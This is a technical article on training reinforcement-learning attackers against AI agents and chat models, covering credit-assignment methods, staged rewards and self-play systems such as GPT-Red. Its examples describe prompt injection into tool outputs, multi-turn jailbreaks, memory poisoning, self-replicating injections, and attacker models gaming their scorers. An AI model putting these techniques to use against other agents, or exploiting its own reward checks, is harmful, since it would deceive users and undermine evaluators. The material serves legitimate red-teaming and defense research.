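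The reward itself has a weakness, because teams of agents also fail when no one attacks them. When Yan and colleagues had three unattacked agents discuss as equals, the team solved 67.5% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. An attacker that did nothing would therefore have earned the reward for a task failure on about a third of them. Subtracting the group mean removes the average rate of such failures on a task, but the failures occur at random among the eight episodes, and the attacker gets credit for whatever it did in the episodes where they occur.

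The idea of broadcasting comes from work on making agents more useful. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, split an agent into four modules: a planner, an executor, a verifier and a generator that writes the final answer. They train only the planner, with a method called Flow-GRPO. A judge model marks the final answer right or wrong, and Flow-GRPO gives that mark to every decision the planner made. They prefer this to scoring intermediate steps because a step's value may emerge only several turns later, and rules for judging steps immediately tend to be brittle. Broadcasting also needs no extra runs or second judge.

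The two methods weight decisions differently. Flow-GRPO averages over the tokens within each turn and then over the turns, so every turn counts equally. Attack-Flow GRPO counts every attacker token equally, so a long reflection has more influence on the update than the one word that indicates whether to attack.

Li and colleagues prove that their multi-turn objective equals an average of single-turn objectives over the situations the planner encounters. This justifies training on one turn at a time, but it doesn't make the final result an accurate measure of any particular turn. Their argument that training steadily improves the planner has a similar gap. It relies on the true advantage of each action, meaning how much better that action is on average than the planner's usual choice in the same situation. Flow-GRPO instead uses the result of one episode, which also depends on every other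 action in that episode.

Training the planner with this method raised its average accuracy on six benchmarks from 38.5% to 55.7%, while fine-tuning it to imitate GPT-4o's decisions lowered accuracy by 19 points. But Li and colleagues limited training episodes to three turns to save time, so broadcasting had to assign credit to only a few decisions per episode.

### How a useless step can earn the most credit

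Suppose the attacker makes eight attempts to spoil the outing, two succeed and there are no penalties. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Adding up the advantages of the episodes in which a step occurs gives its net credit. (This treats the episodes as equally long.)

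| Alteration | Useful? | Successes with it | Failures with it | Net credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | No | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Train times | Yes | 2 | 1 | +2.89 |
| Phone number | No | 2 | 0 | +3.46 |

The attacker altered the weather forecast every time, so the credit from the two successes exactly cancels the blame from the six failures, and the forecast correctly gets a total of zero. The train times correctly get strong positive credit, reduced by 0.58 for the one failure in which they were altered. The phone number had no effect on the outcome, but it gets the most credit because it happened to be altered in both successes and none of the failures.

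Such coincidences average out over many groups. Suppose the attacker alters the phone number in half of all episodes, regardless of what else happens. In groups with two successes, the net credit for this change averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.41. Suppose the attacker also alters the train times in 80% of successes and 40% of failures. The net credit for that change averages 2 × 1.73 × 0.8 − 6 × 0.58 × 0.4, or about +1.39. In a single group, the useless phone number change can easily get more credit than the useful train time change by chance. Over 100 such groups, the standard deviation of the phone number's average credit shrinks to 0.14, and the train times stand out clearly.

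The main problem with broadcasting is variance, which can be reduced by running more episodes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that the variance of the training signal grows in proportion to the number of turns. By that estimate, an attacker with 100 turns per episode would need about a hundred times as many episodes as one with a single turn to get an equally steady signal. Yan and colleagues train for 500 steps, and their algorithm runs one group of eight episodes per step, which would make 4,000 episodes in total.

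The calculation also assumes that the attacker stays the same from group to group, but training changes it. A step that earns credit by chance early in training becomes more common. If it spreads to every episode, its net credit is zero from then on, so the results no longer make it less common. The attacker could then keep altering the phone number, which uses up one of its three chances each time.

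Experiments with conversational attackers give some idea of how often broadcasting misassigns credit. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) took successful attacks on chat models, deleted one earlier turn at a time (an attacker message and its reply), and had the target answer the attacker's last message again. The attack still worked in 52.9% of cases, so broadcasting had rewarded a turn the attack didn't need. In failed attacks, 94.1% of deletions made no difference, and the other 5.9% turned the failure into a success.

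These shares are rough estimates. The target's answers vary from one sample to the next, so some of the changes are due to chance. If two turns do the same job, both look redundant, because removing either one alone changes little. Since the later messages stay fixed, the test also misses turns that mattered because they helped the attacker write better follow-ups.

Blaming every step equally for a failed conversation can also damage things the attacker already does well. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) first trained their attacker, DialTree, to put its reasoning and its message in separate marked fields. It lost this ability during reinforcement learning. Within 40 training steps, nearly all its conversations contained malformed output, and the reward fell to almost zero. Guo and colleagues suspect that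 failed conversations, about 60% of the total early on, were teaching the attacker to avoid correct formatting along with bad strategies. They therefore left the format markers out of the update when the advantage was negative. With this change, fewer than half of the conversations were malformed for most of the training, and the reward rose steadily.

Larger groups helped DialTree as well. Its success rate against a Mistral model rose from 71.5% with 8 conversations per group to 86.5% with 32. Guo and colleagues credit the wider variety of attacks, but a less noisy comparison would have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Longer conversations helped up to five turns, but the success rate fell slightly at seven. Guo and colleagues suspect that a reward given only at the end is too sparse and too late for conversations that long.

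### Does Evo-Attacker solve credit assignment?

Yan and colleagues present Attack-Flow GRPO as a solution to credit assignment over long episodes. In their ablation, the attack without training lowers the team's average score on web tasks by 11.4 points instead of 22.3. This shows that training helps, but an attacker that learned useless habits along with useful ones would also improve. To test whether their method solves credit assignment, they would have to train the same attacker on the same number of episodes with a different way of assigning credit. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include this comparison.

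Another of their results suggests that an attacker can plan well without this training. When they replaced the trained attacker with GPT-4o-mini, keeping the same memory and three stages but doing no training, it lowered the web score by 23.5 points, slightly more than the trained attacker did. On research tasks it did worse, lowering the score by 14.4 points compared with the trained attacker's 18.6.

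A more direct test would take fairly little work because each attack is limited to three alterations. In a test environment, researchers could rerun a successful attack with one alteration undone and see how often the task still fails. Repeating this for each alteration would show which ones mattered in that episode, but not which queries or reflections led to them.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

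Research on ordinary agents does compare credit methods directly. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, noticed that when an agent attempts the same task eight times, it often ends up in the same place more than once, such as the same room or the same page of search results. Their method, GiGPO, finds these repeated states after the episodes are over and compares what the agent did next. Each action gets a second advantage,

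$$A^{S}_{i,t} = \frac{R_{i,t} - \operatorname{mean}(\text{returns of all actions taken from that state})}{\operatorname{std}(\text{the same returns})}$$

and the total is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \omega A^{S}_{i,t}$$

The first term is the whole episode's advantage, broadcast to every step. Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1. The return $R_{i,t}$ is the reward that came after the action, discounted by how long it took to arrive. If the only reward is $R_i$ at the final step $T$, the return is $\gamma^{T-t}R_i$, where $\gamma$ is usually slightly below 1.

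In the outing example, suppose a state includes everything the agent has been told so far. Three episodes reach the phone number lookup with altered train times, two successes and one failure. With no discounting, their mean return is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Altering the phone number gets +0.71 in each of the two successes, so its net credit from this comparison is +1.41, compared with +3.46 from broadcasting. The comparison no longer credits the phone number for damage done by the train times, because all three episodes share that damage. The remaining credit comes from coincidence, which can have a large effect with only three episodes. GiGPO also adds this comparison to the broadcast advantage, so the original error stays in the total.

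Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation with up to 50 steps per episode, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They trained two sizes of Qwen model with the same settings for both methods. The table gives success rates for the version of GiGPO that, like GRPO, divides by the standard deviation.

| Model size | Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
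| 1.5 billion | ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.7% |
| 1.5 billion | WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| 7 billion | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% |
| 7 billion | WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% |

The gains are large, and the comparison takes only about half a second of a six-minute training iteration because it reuses episodes the agent has already run. But broadcasting alone also did well. Plain GRPO raised the share of ALFWorld tasks the smaller model completed from 4.1% to 72.8%, even though the episodes were long. An agent can therefore learn over many steps from broadcasting alone, but it performs considerably worse than it could.

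GiGPO depends on states that repeat. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states did, partly because an untrained agent keeps returning to the same ones. If no state repeats, the second advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. Agents that read and write free text rarely see exactly the same thing twice. *STAPO* (2026) addresses this by matching structured observations exactly and free text by similarity.

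Another solution is to create the shared states on purpose. *RTPO* (2026) describes a method that stops at a chosen turn, lets the agent continue from there in several ways, and compares the results. The method in *AT²PO* (2026) grows a tree of continuations and passes the results back from the ends of the branches. The value of each branching point is a weighted average of the branches below it, which gives more weight to branches where the model was less certain what to write.

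Even a perfect match leaves some noise because, as *RTPO* points out, a good action can still end in failure if there is a mistake later in the episode. Running several continuations for each action would average out this noise, but Feng and colleagues consider fresh runs from every state too computationally demanding. For Evo-Attacker, each continuation would require running the whole team of agents to the end of its task.

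### Could an attacker use shared states?

To compare two alterations fairly, researchers would have to restore the whole team of agents to the same state, including the messages between agents that the attacker never sees. Zhang shows that if they do this and test both alterations under the same conditions, the average difference in results is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the alterations' effects. This is possible in a test environment that saves checkpoints, but hardly possible against a live service.

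Matching on visible text alone can give a badly wrong estimate of an action's effect. In Zhang's example, a hidden coin flip determines the action, the visible text is always the same, and every episode succeeds. These records are equally consistent with the action raising the chance of success by 50 percentage points or lowering it by 50, so no analysis of the text, actions and results can determine which is true.

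The trap works because the hidden fact influences the choice. During training, an attacker's choice depends only on its input and random sampling, so if two episodes match on the complete input, the messages the attacker can't see add only noise. But the input includes the history of tool calls and the memories the attacker has retrieved, so after the first turn the same input hardly ever occurs twice. A looser match finds more pairs, but whatever it ignores may have affected both the choice and the result.

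GiGPO's discount would cause a further problem because it gives more credit to actions closer to the reward. That makes sense for a shopper who should buy the right item soon, but it can misdirect credit in an attack. Suppose the book club's agent looks up the train times twice and the service returns the same answer both times. The attacker alters the first result and leaves the second alone, and the plan fails because of the alteration. If the software treats the two lookups as the same state, the discount gives more credit to leaving the result alone than to altering it.

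No published attacker against tool-using agents seems to use GiGPO or the related methods. WebShop would be an obvious benchmark to try them on, since Feng and colleagues found repeated states there and Yan and colleagues attack agents on it.

DialTree comes closest, although its targets are chat models. At each point in a conversation, the attacker writes several alternative messages and the target answers each one, which splits the conversation into branches. The software discards branches that are malformed or off topic and limits how many remain. Branching raised the success rate by an average of 9.8 points across three targets, compared with separate conversations that used the same discarding rules. Removing those rules lowered the success rate by about 25 points.

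Guo and colleagues still give each complete conversation a single advantage, so they don't compare messages at the point where the branches split. Branching may improve credit anyway, because an opening message shared by four branches collects the advantages of all four. Its credit then depends on how well it worked on average rather than on one lucky or unlucky ending. Branching also makes the attacks more varied. With four branches per turn, a standard measure of similarity between conversations fell from 0.55 to 0.16. The 9.8 points could come from either effect.

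*MJ* rejects GiGPO for conversation attackers because open-ended text rarely repeats. Its own method relies heavily on a judge that scores every reply. If the only reward came at the end, one of the method's two formulas would give every turn the same advantage, as broadcasting does. *TROJail* (2025) describes an attacker that keeps the final reward and adds scores for individual turns, based on patterns in earlier successful attacks.

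## Rewarding single turns and stages

An attacker that gets one final score for many decisions needs many episodes to learn which ones mattered. Researchers can reduce the number of episodes needed by scoring each message in a conversation, the words within a message, or the stages an attack has to pass through. These partial rewards arrive sooner and vary more from attempt to attempt than the final score does. However, training may then reward the attacker for steps that are supposed to lead to success, even when they don't.

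### A separate reward for every turn

*Learning to Attack and Defend* describes AdvGRPO, a method from Microsoft researchers for training attackers against chat models. A conversation lasts up to five turns and stops early if a reply scores above 0.9. After each reply a judge model, GPT-4.1, scores from 0 to 1 how far that reply meets the attacker's goal. Each turn then becomes its own training example. The advantage of turn $k$ in conversation $i$ is

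$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all turns of all conversations about the same goal. Eight conversations of five turns give 40 examples. A message that the target refuses earns almost nothing, even if the conversation later succeeds.

This score covers only the target's replies, so the judge also scores the attacker's messages for staying on the goal, following the assigned strategy and making sense. In longer attacks, it also considers how the messages build on each other. Attackers that reason before writing get another score for their reasoning. AdvGRPO normalises each kind of score separately before adding them up, because otherwise the one that varies most would dominate the total.

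The trained 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 90% of cases on AdvBench and 91% on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. The same model without training reached 59% and 60%. SEMA, an earlier attacker of the same size that writes all its messages before the conversation starts and learns from the final reply, reached 92.5% and 84.5%. The two attackers differ in several ways, including whether they see the target's replies, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of turn rewards. The paper's ablation doesn't isolate it either, because it only removes parts of the joint training of attacker and defender.

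### When turn rewards and the final result disagree

Suppose the book club has a chatbot that knows the title of Friday's surprise book and must not reveal it. An attacker has two messages to get the title. If it opens by asking for a hint, the chatbot names the genre and then refuses to say more. It can instead open with small talk about what the members have read. The chatbot's first reply then reveals nothing, but its second sometimes mentions the title. A judge gives 0.4 for the genre and 1 for the title.

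| Conversation | Opening | Reward, turn 1 | Reward, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hint | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | Hint | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | Small talk | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Small talk | 0 | 0 |

Only small talk ever gets the title, but a reward for the first turn alone favours the hint. *MJ* tries to fix this by giving each turn credit for what comes later as well. It defines the return of a turn as its own reward plus all later ones, $R_{i,t} = r_{i,t} + R_{i,t+1}$, and computes two kinds of credit:

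$$I_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t} - \operatorname{mean}(r_t)}{\operatorname{std}(r_t)}, \qquad F_{i,t} = \frac{R_{i,t+1} - \operatorname{mean}(R_{t+1})}{\operatorname{std}(R_{t+1})}$$

Unlike AdvGRPO, the method averages over the same turn in every conversation, so it compares opening turns only with other opening turns. One version uses $I_{i,t} + \alpha F_{i,t}$ as the advantage, with a fixed $\alpha$. The other normalises the whole return $R_{i,t}$ at once.

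The next table adds up the credit that each opening would get in the example.

| How the opening gets credit | Hint | Small talk |
|---|---|---|
| Turn rewards, all turns pooled | +1.03 | −1.33 |
| Turn 1 reward only ($\alpha = 0$) | +2.00 | −2.00 |
| Immediate plus future credit ($\alpha = 1$) | +0.85 | −0.85 |
| Whole return | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| Final result, broadcast to both turns | −1.15 | +1.15 |

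(The pooled row uses only the scores for the chatbot's replies. AdvGRPO's score for the attacker's messages might favour the small talk.)

Future credit with $\alpha = 1$ still ranks asking for a hint above small talk, because normalising the two parts separately gives the small but reliable gain from a hint more weight than the large, uncertain gain from small talk. Reversing the order would take an $\alpha$ above 1.73. The whole return correctly ranks small talk first, but only because the judge scored the genre at just 0.4. If the judge had given it 0.6, asking for a hint would earn more on average than small talk (0.6 against 0.5), and the attacker would learn an opening that never gets the title.

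*MJ* measured the effect of future credit on attackers trained against a Llama model. It counted a case as a success if any reply in any of three five-turn conversations met the goal. With immediate credit only, the attacker succeeded in 90.6% of cases. This rose to 95.9% with $\alpha = 0.5$, 97.3% with $\alpha = 1$ and 97.8% with the whole return. In a separate set of runs, giving every turn the last turn's reward led to success in 97.2% of cases. So an attacker rewarded only for immediate progress seems to do worse than one that gets the same reward for every turn.

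When the attacker had only one conversation per case, the two versions of turn-level credit did beat broadcasting, succeeding in 87.4% and 87.8% of cases compared with 84.1%. Even this lead may partly come from how *MJ* counts successes, because a breakthrough on turn two counts, but the broadcasting attacker trained only on the reward for turn five. When only the last reply counted, the whole-return attacker succeeded in 71.4% of cases and SEMA in 71.1%, although SEMA's attacker was a smaller model.

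He and colleagues take a middle course with a method called TRACE. It keeps the final result as the main reward and changes how the turns share it:

$$A_{i,t} = m_{i,t}A_i + p_{i,t}$$

The multipliers $m_{i,t}$ average 1 over a conversation, and $p_{i,t}$ is a penalty of 0.04 for a turn that the target refuses. In a successful conversation, TRACE applies the deletion test described earlier and gives more credit to turns whose removal makes the final answer less harmful. If only one of the first four turns mattered in a successful five-turn conversation, its multiplier would be about 1.8 and the other three would get about 0.7 each. Those three still earn credit because TRACE, as configured, splits 60% of the credit equally among all turns.

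Deleting a turn from a failed conversation rarely changes anything, so TRACE uses a different rule for failures. It penalizes turns more heavily if they are unusual for successful attacks on the same target, such as an openly harmful first message or a message that strays from the goal. He and colleagues first run ordinary GRPO against each target to learn what successful attacks usually look like.

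Plain GRPO succeeded in 72.4% of single attempts, averaged over three targets and three benchmarks. Dividing the credit for successes among turns raised this to 77.5%, also dividing the blame for failures raised it to 81.6%, and adding the refusal penalty raised it to 85.0%. This is the clearest evidence that knowing which turns mattered helps a conversational attacker, because each step adds one element to the same training method. The refusal penalty is also a partial reward, but it is very small compared with the reward for the final result.

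### Separating planning from writing

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, split the attacker into two policies. At each turn, a planner reads the goal and the conversation and produces a guide, such as a role to play. A writer, which is not given the goal, turns the guide into a message. The planner composes the guide freely in one version and chooses from ten templates in another.

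The planner learns from an estimate of how useful a guide $g_t$ is at a given point $s_t$ in the conversation:

$$Q(s_t, g_t) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[h(v_t) - h(a_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\bigr]$$

Here $a_t$ is the attacker's message, $v_t$ is the target's reply, and $h$ is the probability that a guard model, a classifier for harmful text, assigns to "unsafe". The planner earns a high reward when the reply is harmful and the message looks harmless. $V(s_{t+1})$ is the expected value of continuing from the next turn, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, so an opening message that earns no immediate reward can still have a high value. Belaire and colleagues use PPO, which trains a second model to estimate these values from many conversations.

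The writer's score $G$ for a message is $h(v_t) - h(a_t)$ plus a measure of how closely the message matches the guide. To divide this score among the tokens, the software masks some of them and scores the message again. The reward of token $\tau$ is the average drop over all masks $m$ that cover it:

$$r(\tau) = \operatorname{mean}_{m \ni \tau}\bigl[G(a_t) - G(a_t - m)\bigr]$$

Masking every combination would take too long, so the method masks only single tokens and pairs, chosen from the five tokens that receive the most attention in the guard model. Pairs matter when two tokens have the same effect. If removing either one changes nothing but removing both lowers the score by 0.8, single masks alone would give both tokens zero. With pairs, each token is in five masks, one of which causes the drop, so each gets 0.8 / 5 = 0.16.

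This test's weakness is that the target never answers the masked message. The software keeps the original reply and reruns only the guard model. This saves compute, but a token's credit then measures how much it changes the guard model's assessment of the exchange, and the target might have given the same reply without that token. TRACE's deletion test is more direct because the target answers again.

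Belaire and colleagues measured success within five turns against Llama-3.1-8B, training different parts of the attacker.

| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Planner and writer both trained | 75.2% |
| Only the writer trained, planner frozen | 47.0% |
| Only the planner trained, writer frozen | 40.7% |
| Trained writer without a planner | 31.2% |
| No training | 2.1% |

Adding an untrained planner gains 16 points, and training it adds another 28. The advantage persists in 30-turn conversations, where the full attacker reached 95% against the same model and the writer alone reached 35%. Against GPT-4o, which neither had trained against, they reached 55% and 12.5%. In a separate comparison, masking with pairs worked better than using single masks or spreading the reward evenly over the tokens.

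All of this depends on a guard model that can score any text for harm. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks may lack such a score, and leave attacks on tool-using agents for future work. A guard model would rate a calendar entry about biscuits as harmless whether the entry was on the right day or the wrong one.

### Rewarding the stages of an attack

Attacks on agents often have stages that a program can check. For example, Mara's agent has to read the notes, call the calendar tool, and fill in the right day and words. A staged reward gives partial credit for each stage completed.

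Rewarding stages can also distinguish between failures that would otherwise earn the same score. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, by researchers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, describes this for systems that filter requests before the model sees them. A blocked request earns 0, while a request that passes the filter and gets an answer can earn an intermediate score even if the answer breaks no policy. Without the intermediate score, a group in which some attacks passed the filter but none succeeded would give GRPO no training signal.

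A small course project by Stanford students tried staged rewards on a different kind of attack. The attacker plants a false entry in the long-term memory of a finance assistant, for example a wrong amount for the rent. The attack succeeds if the assistant later finds the entry and uses it in an answer. The reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 r_{\text{found}} + w_2 r_{\text{framing}} + w_3 r_{\text{used}} - w_4 \mathbf{1}[\text{entry is true}]$$

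The first term rewards an entry that ranks high in the assistant's memory search, the second rewards one that reads like a credible update, and the third rewards an answer that uses the false value.

In 600 test episodes, the search returned the planted entry among its top five results 96.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% for random choices. But the assistant used the false value in only 8.8% of episodes. So the attacker learned to get its entry retrieved, the stage that was rewarded early and reliably.

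The project's results can't show that staged rewards work better than a sparse reward. The students write that training on the final result alone failed, but give no figures. Their "sparse" baseline made random choices without training, and they measured only how often the search found its entries. The target was a single small model with invented data, and the same model served as the judge during training.

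### How attackers collect partial rewards

The last term in the students' formula penalizes planted entries that state the true rent. Before it was added, the attacker earned the early reward with such entries because the memory search found them easily, even though they could never mislead anyone. Even with the penalty, 5.5% of the entries in the final test stated the true rent.

In longer conversations, the attackers in *Learning to Attack and Defend* often made a similar mistake, writing harmful content themselves instead of trying to get it from the target. The researchers added a rule that scores the attacker's message zero when it is formatted like an answer, for instance with code blocks or numbered lists.

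The simplest case is RL-Hammer's format reward, which Wen and colleagues report led the attacker to neglect attacking even when the reward had a small weight. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight, as it does for AutoInject's preference score. Suppose all eight attacks in a group fail and four of them have the right format. Those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whether correct format is worth 0.05 or 0.5. As long as every attack fails, a small format reward therefore trains the attacker as strongly as a large one.

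But if one of the four well-formatted attacks also works and earns 1.05, its advantage is about +2.64, and the other three get about −0.29 each. The small weight then has the intended effect, but only in groups that contain a success, and those groups are missing when the target is strong.

RL-Hammer's final recipe therefore gives no reward for format alone. The judge in AdvGRPO similarly multiplies its criteria, so a reply has to meet several of them to score well. Multiplication also makes the reward sparse again, so it suits requirements like formatting better than stages meant to guide the attacker towards its first success.

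### When the scorer is wrong

In these examples, the scorer worked as designed, but the attacker found an easy way to earn points. Scorers also make mistakes, and the Commonwealth Bank researchers studied two kinds of mistake in a system that attacks guardrails for financial services.

In one kind of error, the judge counts an attack as a success when the chatbot breaks a different policy from the one targeted. For example, an attack meant to elicit forbidden investment advice has failed if the chatbot reveals a phone number instead, but the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes counted such cases as successes. The researchers searched for cases in which the judge's explanation suggested this error, and one of them confirmed 274 by hand. When asked whether the reply broke the intended policy, a second model, TypeSafe Jev, rejected 223 of the 274.

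Jev might also remove useful rewards along with false ones. In a larger log of attacks, it rejected about a third of the attacks Opus had counted as successes, and nobody has checked how many of those were real. The researchers also trained a small model, Laya, on Opus's verdicts, which raised Laya's agreement with Opus from 53% to 92%. But a model can reach high agreement by copying the judge's mistakes, and they didn't test Laya on the 274 false successes.

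The other kind of error is rewarding attacks that are invalid from the start. In one task, the attacker has to write a text containing a particular piece of personal data, and it earns a reward if a detector misses the data. If the attacker leaves the data out, the detector has nothing to find, and the attack can look like a success. The remedy is to check that the data is present before giving a reward. On 800 texts written by the attacker, an older language-model check accepted 13.5% of the texts that lacked the data. Jev accepted 2.5% of them and wrongly rejected 3% of the valid texts.

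If the target returns nothing or the software can't read the judge's verdict, the system scores the attack as a failure and leaves it out of the update.

Neither test shows how much scoring errors harm the attacker, because the researchers didn't retrain it with the better checks. The 274 cases don't show how common the errors are either, because the researchers went looking for them. But even a rare false success matters under GRPO. In this system, 12 attacks share a goal. If one gets full credit by mistake and the other 11 get none, its advantage is about +2.4 and theirs are about −0.2 each, so the update pushes the attacker strongly towards an attack that didn't work.

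### Choosing between partial and final rewards

The final outcome is the safer reward if the attacker already succeeds sometimes and a program can check the result. It rewards only success, and with enough episodes GRPO can learn from it even over many steps. TRACE shows that credit assignment can be improved without giving up the outcome reward. Its method requires rerunning the target, which takes much less compute for one chat reply than for a whole team of agents.

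Partial rewards are worth the risk when final successes are too rare to learn from. They work best for a stage that every successful attack must pass through and that a program can check. The stage must also result from the attack. Suppose Mara asks her agent to summarise the notes and add the next meeting to her calendar. The agent will call the calendar tool whatever the planted paragraph contains, so rewarding that call would give every paragraph the same reward, and the attacker would learn nothing from it. Rewarding a calendar entry on Friday would be better, unless Mara's meeting is also on Friday.

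A stage reward should also shrink or disappear once the attacker starts achieving real successes, as AutoInject's preference score does. Researchers can track the final outcome separately throughout training. If the partial reward keeps rising but the number of checked successes doesn't, as with the planted rent entries, the attacker is probably learning the wrong thing or has reached a stage that the reward can't help it pass.

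## Testing drafts on a simulated target and training by self-play

Partial progress can also guide an attacker without earning it any reward. Suppose the member of Mara's book club has a copy of her agent to practise on. When the copy reads his first draft, it opens the calendar but enters "bring biscuits" on the wrong day, Thursday. He rewrites the part about the day, tests the draft again, and puts it in the real notes only once the copy gets everything right. An attacker model can test and revise its drafts in the same way, while training rewards only the attack it finally submits. The attacker then has no reason to aim for near misses like the Thursday entry, but it can still use them to see which part of the draft to fix.

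### An attacker for the Atlas browser agent

OpenAI first described such an attacker in December 2025, in the same post as the resignation email. While reasoning, the attacker can send a candidate text to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the text several times before choosing a final version.

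OpenAI gives three reasons for using reinforcement learning. The most important here is that it can learn from rare and delayed successes, which are typical of attacks that require many steps, such as making an agent send an email or make a bank transfer. It also turns the company's best models directly into attackers, so the attackers improve as the models do. Finally, it can use large amounts of computing power to try strategies and keep the ones that work.

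According to OpenAI, the attacker steered the agent through harmful workflows of tens or hundreds of steps, while most earlier automated attacks tried to make the agent produce a particular phrase or a single tool call. The post gives no success rates and no comparison with an untrained attacker, so it doesn't show how much the training contributed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) described a simpler version two months earlier. Its attacker sends a candidate to the defended system, reads the output and a score, and revises over five rounds. GRPO then compares whole sessions, each scored by its best attempt. This rewards luck more than scoring a single submitted attack would. If each draft independently has a 10% chance of working, at least one of five works in 41% of sessions, while a single submitted draft works in 10%. An attacker that has to submit one text does better if it finds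 one that works reliably.

### How ordinary tasks become attack environments

GPT-Red, OpenAI's larger attacker from July 2026, needed many different environments to train in. Wallace and colleagues built most of them from tasks OpenAI already used to train agents to do useful work. Each task has a request, some tools and a check of whether the agent did the work. To turn a task into an attack environment, the software interrupts the agent at a tool call and lets the attacker edit a marked part of the tool's output. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the agent to leak simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory.

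The marked part might be the text of one website in a search, the description of a calendar event, the output of a developer-defined function, or a file in a coding project. As OpenAI adds new kinds of ordinary tasks, it gets new attack environments with little extra work.

In some environments, the attacker has to submit an image, such as a web page banner or a scanned document, and gets access to an image generator. If its image replaces one that the user needs, the new image must preserve the facts in the original so that the agent can still do its job.

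Two other groups of environments have no tool return to edit. In one, the attacker writes a message that should have lower priority than the developer's instructions and tries to make the target break one of those instructions, such as a rule never to reveal a PIN. In the other, the attacker tries to get forbidden content from a chat model, and a rubric measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red was trained less on images, longer conversations and forbidden content than on the rest.

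Researchers can also change the attacker's goal while keeping the same environment. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its attackers had found prompt injections that copy themselves. According to a trade report, CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI kept the usual kind of goal but added the condition that the target also had to repeat the injected text where other people or agents could read it. In the resulting examples, agents copied the text into their own emails and files. OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tool calls.

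### The self-play loop

Self-play means training the attacker and its targets at the same time, so each learns from the other's latest behavior. Wallace and colleagues start with models that can already reason well and repeat seven steps:

1. The software picks an environment, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and one of several targets.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually a tool call, and a goal that suits it. The attacker also gets whatever the threat model allows it to know.
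3. The attacker tests drafts on the target and then submits one attack. The software throws away the target's practice runs.
4. The software checks that the attack and the environment are valid. An invalid attack gets a reward of 0.
5. The software inserts the submitted attack at the chosen place, and the target carries on from there.
6. The software computes separate rewards for the attacker and the target.
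7. Reinforcement learning updates both models, each on its own attempt and reward.

In step 3, the attacker has a terminal and a tool for querying the target. It saves a draft as a file and gives the tool the file's location. The tool can return the target's run and token probabilities, along with comments from judge models. Since the draft is in a file, the attacker can change one sentence without rewriting the whole draft.

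GPT-Red can also write programs that run many tests at once. In one published example, it tested five variants of an attack five times each. Four variants worked every time, and the fifth worked once. GPT-Red submitted one of the four, and that variant worked again.

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues mixed in ordinary training tasks so that it would keep following instructions and remain honest. The run used computing power on the scale of a production model's and is the largest published safety training run of its kind. *CoER*, an academic project from the same year (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), ran self-play between two 9-billion-parameter models on 56 graphics processors.

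### Invalid attacks and unequal rewards

Step 4 matters because the attacker edits the record of an agent's run and could otherwise win easily by changing things no outsider controls, such as the format of the search tool's output. Programs and language models check each submission. Depending on the environment, they may require it to fit the expected format of a tool return or stay under a length limit.

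Attacks that seek forbidden content must pass two more filters. The first rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation or similar change. The formatting rule in *Learning to Attack and Defend* blocks much the same shortcut. The second filter rejects messages that no plausible user would send.

Wallace and colleagues inspected examples and judged the checks highly effective, but they give no error rates. Their attackers still found loopholes in the scoring. In one environment, the developer's instructions forbade unusual symbols, so an attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploited ambiguous cases like this. A check on what the attacker edited won't catch such an attack, because it follows the threat model's rules as written.

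The rewards in step 6 are usually asymmetric. The attacker needs only a valid attack that achieves its goal, while the target has to resist the attack and also complete the user's task. OpenAI hasn't published the values, but Zhang and colleagues use the same principle and give theirs. In the biscuit example, an attack in the correct format would lead to these rewards:

| What the agent does | Attacker | Target |
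|---|---|---|
| Writes the summary and adds no biscuit entry | 0.05 | 1 |
| Does neither | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Adds the biscuit entry, with or without the summary | 1 | −1 |

The second row shows why the rewards don't simply mirror each other. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that never read the notes would be a perfect defender. *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025) describes an earlier self-play method, Self-RedTeam, that does treat training as a zero-sum game and has a single model alternate between the two roles. Wallace and colleagues also use mirrored rewards in many of the environments where the attacker tries to break a developer's rule. In those environments, following the rule is the target's whole task.

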